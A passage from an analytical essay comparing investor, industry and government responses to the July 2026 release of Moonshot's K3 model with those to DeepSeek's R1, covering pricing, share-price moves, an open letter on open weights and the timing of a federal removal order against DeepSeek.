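R1 had cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1. K3 cost half as much per output token as Sol, but the saving was smaller in use. K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the index, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of the $2,437 it cost to run K3 on the index. Sol cost only 41 per cent more for the same tests and was twice as fast.

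Customers who mainly wanted a low price could already choose xAI's Grok 4.5 or GLM-5.2 from China's Zhipu AI. K3 was expensive by Chinese standards. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* gives K3's blended price as $2.30 per million tokens, against $1.40 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.90 for GLM-5.2.

Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, but fewer companies could run them than could run R1. A single eight-chip H20 server could hold all of R1. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes and would need four of those servers. Storing the parameters more compactly would mean fewer servers.

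Unlike DeepSeek with V3, Moonshot also did not claim that its model was cheap to train. Some coverage still presented K3 as a bargain. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported the company's claim to rival the best American models "at a fraction of the cost". K3's price per token was a fraction of theirs, but a much larger one than R1's had been.

### Which shares fell

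Taboga compared price changes around the two releases. The January figures cover one trading day and the July figures cover two (16 and 17 July).

| Share or index | R1, January 2025 | K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductors) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
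| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia's loss in July was not much more than one would expect in a falling market. With the same illustrative beta of 2 used for January 2025, its abnormal return was:

−4.6 − (2 × −1.5) = −1.6 per cent

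The same calculation gives about −14 per cent for January 2025.

Two Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, had the largest losses in July. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted both images and video directly. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 and could interpret images. The Standard reported that Goldman Sachs attributed the two companies' losses to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead.

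Taboga concludes that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 suggested that AI might need fewer chips, which was bad for chipmakers. K3 added another strong supplier at existing prices, a problem for companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have large cloud, shopping or messaging businesses, and their shares barely fell. Investors had no such doubts about Moonshot itself, which was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion.

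The losses at Zhipu and MiniMax are weaker evidence for this than they look. Neither company's shares were trading in January 2025, and if they had been, R1 might have hurt them just as badly. Zhipu's shares were also unusually volatile, and had risen as much as 40 per cent in a burst of buying less than four weeks before K3.

Companies that appear in both columns allow a fairer comparison, and they mostly support Taboga. Nvidia did much better in July 2026 than in January 2025, while Alphabet, Meta and Amazon did worse. The gains at Meta and Amazon in January 2025 had suggested that investors were not very worried about Chinese competition, so their losses in July 2026 suggest that investors had become more worried. But Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI, hardly fell.

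### How much of the fall K3 caused

Taboga lists three other influences on share prices that week: companies were reporting earnings, investors were already marking down chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Fortune (2026) also reported that the chip sell-off had begun before K3. On 17 July, shares in SoftBank fell by 9 per cent and those in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell by 7 per cent, even though TSMC's quarterly operating profit had risen by 77 per cent. Stock indices in South Korea and Taiwan lost more than 6 per cent, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026).

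The timing is another problem for the American figures. Gordon's article on the launch appeared at 9:10 pm on Thursday, New York time, after the market had closed. Alphabet had already fallen 4 per cent that day, most of its two-day loss. The Nasdaq 100 lost 3.1 per cent over the two days, but Morningstar reported that the broader Nasdaq Composite lost only 1.4 per cent on the Friday. Some traders may have heard about K3 earlier on Thursday. Even so, perhaps half of the fall in American technology shares came before most investors knew about the model, and the matching 1.5 per cent falls in the S&P 500 are probably a coincidence.

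Headlines attributed much more to K3. Securities Times' *Kimi击穿开源天花板，全球科技股3日蒸发4700亿美元* ("Kimi breaks through the open-source ceiling") linked the model to a $470 billion loss in global technology shares over three days. A TechTimes headline that Taboga cites put the loss at $3.3 trillion for chip shares alone. Chip shares are part of technology shares, so these figures cannot describe the same fall.

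Estimates for the private laboratories differ just as widely. An analyst at the trading firm IG said that K3 had taken $314 billion off the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Taboga used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, which fell by 5.0 per cent for OpenAI and 1.8 per cent for Anthropic. The two estimates could both be right only if the companies were worth more than $6 trillion together, or if the estimates cover different periods. Few people trade these contracts, so neither estimate is reliable.

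Even with cleaner data, two cases could not show why Nvidia held up better the second time. K3's ordinary price may explain it, or investors may have learned from R1, having seen Nvidia's revenue keep growing after they sold its shares. On Monday 20 July, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose as much as 5.4 per cent because investors expected competition between AI developers to increase infrastructure spending. Nadella and other American executives had made a similar argument in January 2025, when few investors accepted it.

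A model with both K3's ability and R1's low price would help separate these explanations. If Nvidia's shares hardly moved after its release, learning would be the better explanation. K3 does refute the simpler idea that any Chinese model close to the frontier will make Nvidia's shares crash.

### New models and an open letter

A few days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Google released several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was fast and efficient for its ability. K3 was the slowest model in Taboga's comparison, so Gemini competed with K3 on speed, where K3 was weakest.

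Neither company could have trained a leading model in a few days, so K3 could only have affected the release dates, as R1 may have done with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. Some commentators suggested that American laboratories hold back finished models and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga found the sequence consistent with this but knew of no public evidence for it.

A delay between finishing a model and releasing it would not prove the suggestion, because laboratories need time for safety tests and for preparing to serve customers. Better evidence would be an internal schedule with a later date for Opus 5, or employees saying that managers had held back a model that was ready to sell. Without either, it is just as likely that Anthropic and Google released their models on schedule.

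American companies also responded differently to K3, mainly with better models, whereas OpenAI had responded to R1 by giving more away for free and promising open weights. This fits the difference in price, because a competitor that charges nearly as much puts little pressure on a company to give things away. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had also already released open-weight models by then.

On 24 July Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI laboratories, published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Taboga says it warned that banning Chinese models outright would deny American businesses access to cheap AI, reduce the competition domestic suppliers face, and possibly slow the spread of AI.

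Eight days was enough time to write the letter, so K3 may have prompted it. But the argument about banning Chinese models was at least a year old, and the best-known bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, dated from June 2025. Nvidia had a commercial reason to organise the letter, because anyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips. The title presented this interest as a national one, as companies had often done in their submissions on the AI Action Plan.

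American laboratories were more surprising signatories, since they compete with the Chinese models. In March 2025 OpenAI had wanted allied countries to ban some of those models in return for unrestricted access to chips. By July 2026 several laboratories had open-weight models of their own to protect, and broad restrictions might have affected those too.

### Washington and Beijing

Chow (2026) reported on 22 July that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Chow described three questions facing policymakers: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. "I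 don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

In January 2025 officials had talked mostly about chips and users' data. By July 2026 the distillation accusations had made access to American models a more important issue. In February 2026 Anthropic had complained about 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, more than 20 times as many as to DeepSeek. The exchanges attributed to Moonshot concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which were also K3's strengths. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such material to train K3.

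Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying explains all of K3's ability. A model that imitates another model's answers does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a probability *ε* of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in a task of *T* steps is:

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error over 100 steps. K3 did well on long projects, which suggests that Moonshot taught it more than imitation. But developers can tune a model for particular tests, so K3's scores do not prove this.

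Chow's three questions are about America's lead rather than investors' losses. If share prices had held steady, that would be good evidence that officials weren't reacting to the markets. But American indices fell again, and investors and officials learned about K3 at the same time. The K3 episode is therefore no more useful than R1 for telling whether officials reacted to the markets or whether officials and investors both reacted to the same news.

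A photograph in Fortune (2026) shows President Xi at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's release. Officials plan such events well in advance, so his attendance was not a response to K3, just as Liang's meeting with the premier was not a response to R1. Moonshot may have timed the release for the conference, but nobody has shown that it did.

Local officials were quick to claim the success. On 18 July, nine days before K3's weights were due, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) praised it as the largest open-source model in the world. Securities Times, which belongs to People's Daily, mentioned foreign investors' losses in its headline, whereas the state broadcaster's January 2025 profile of Liang had not mentioned share prices. This is weak evidence of a change in official attitudes,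 because a financial newspaper would naturally cover share prices.

### The date of the removal order

The Homeland Security Department's order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, eight days after K3's release. It would be easy to conclude that K3 alarmed the government into acting. The law behind the order makes that very unlikely, because it requires several steps, set out in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts* and eCFR's *Part 201-1—General Regulations* (2021):

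1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which represents at least 12 agencies and parts of agencies, begins to evaluate a supplier. One of its members, the head of another agency or a credible outside source can prompt it to do so.
2. The council recommends an order. It must summarise the risks and explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough.
3. The council notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object.
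4. The homeland security secretary reviews the recommendation and any objection, and may then issue the order.

If DeepSeek had its full 30 days, it must have received the notice by 24 June, 22 days before K3's release, and the evaluation must have begun even earlier. The statute does not explicitly require the secretary to wait the full 30 days, and DeepSeek could have replied sooner. But completing all four steps in eight days would have been extraordinarily fast for a council that had issued its first order only the year before.

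K3 could still have affected the last step. The secretary may have had the recommendation for some time and signed it when Chinese AI was in the news. The date is poor evidence of that, because Chinese companies often release strong models. If we assume, for illustration, that one makes headlines about once a month, roughly a quarter of all dates fall within eight days after such a release.

The order does not cover Moonshot, but K3 may still have influenced it. The secretary could not simply have added Moonshot to an order about DeepSeek, because the council would have had to evaluate and notify the company separately.

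The department's stated reasons are also weaker evidence of its motives than they appear. The regulations define supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage, surveillance, stolen data and similar dangers, and the law does not allow an order based only on foreign ownership. Officials would therefore have had to cite data and security flaws even if they mainly feared losing the AI race.

The government's delay of nearly three months in publishing the order has a precedent. The first order under the law, against the software company Acronis, took effect on 11 July 2025, but the government published it 69 days later, on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). Most of the DeepSeek delay could therefore have occurred without any wish to avoid offending Beijing. The law also required the council to keep its notice to DeepSeek confidential until the order was issued, so officials may have begun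 before K3 without any public sign.

The open letter on open weights has the same date as the order. Its signatories were probably not responding to the order, which was not public until October, and the department could not have prepared the order in reply to a letter published that day. The date on the council's notice to DeepSeek would be far more informative than either of these coincidences, because if it is earlier than 16 July, K3 cannot have prompted the recommendation.
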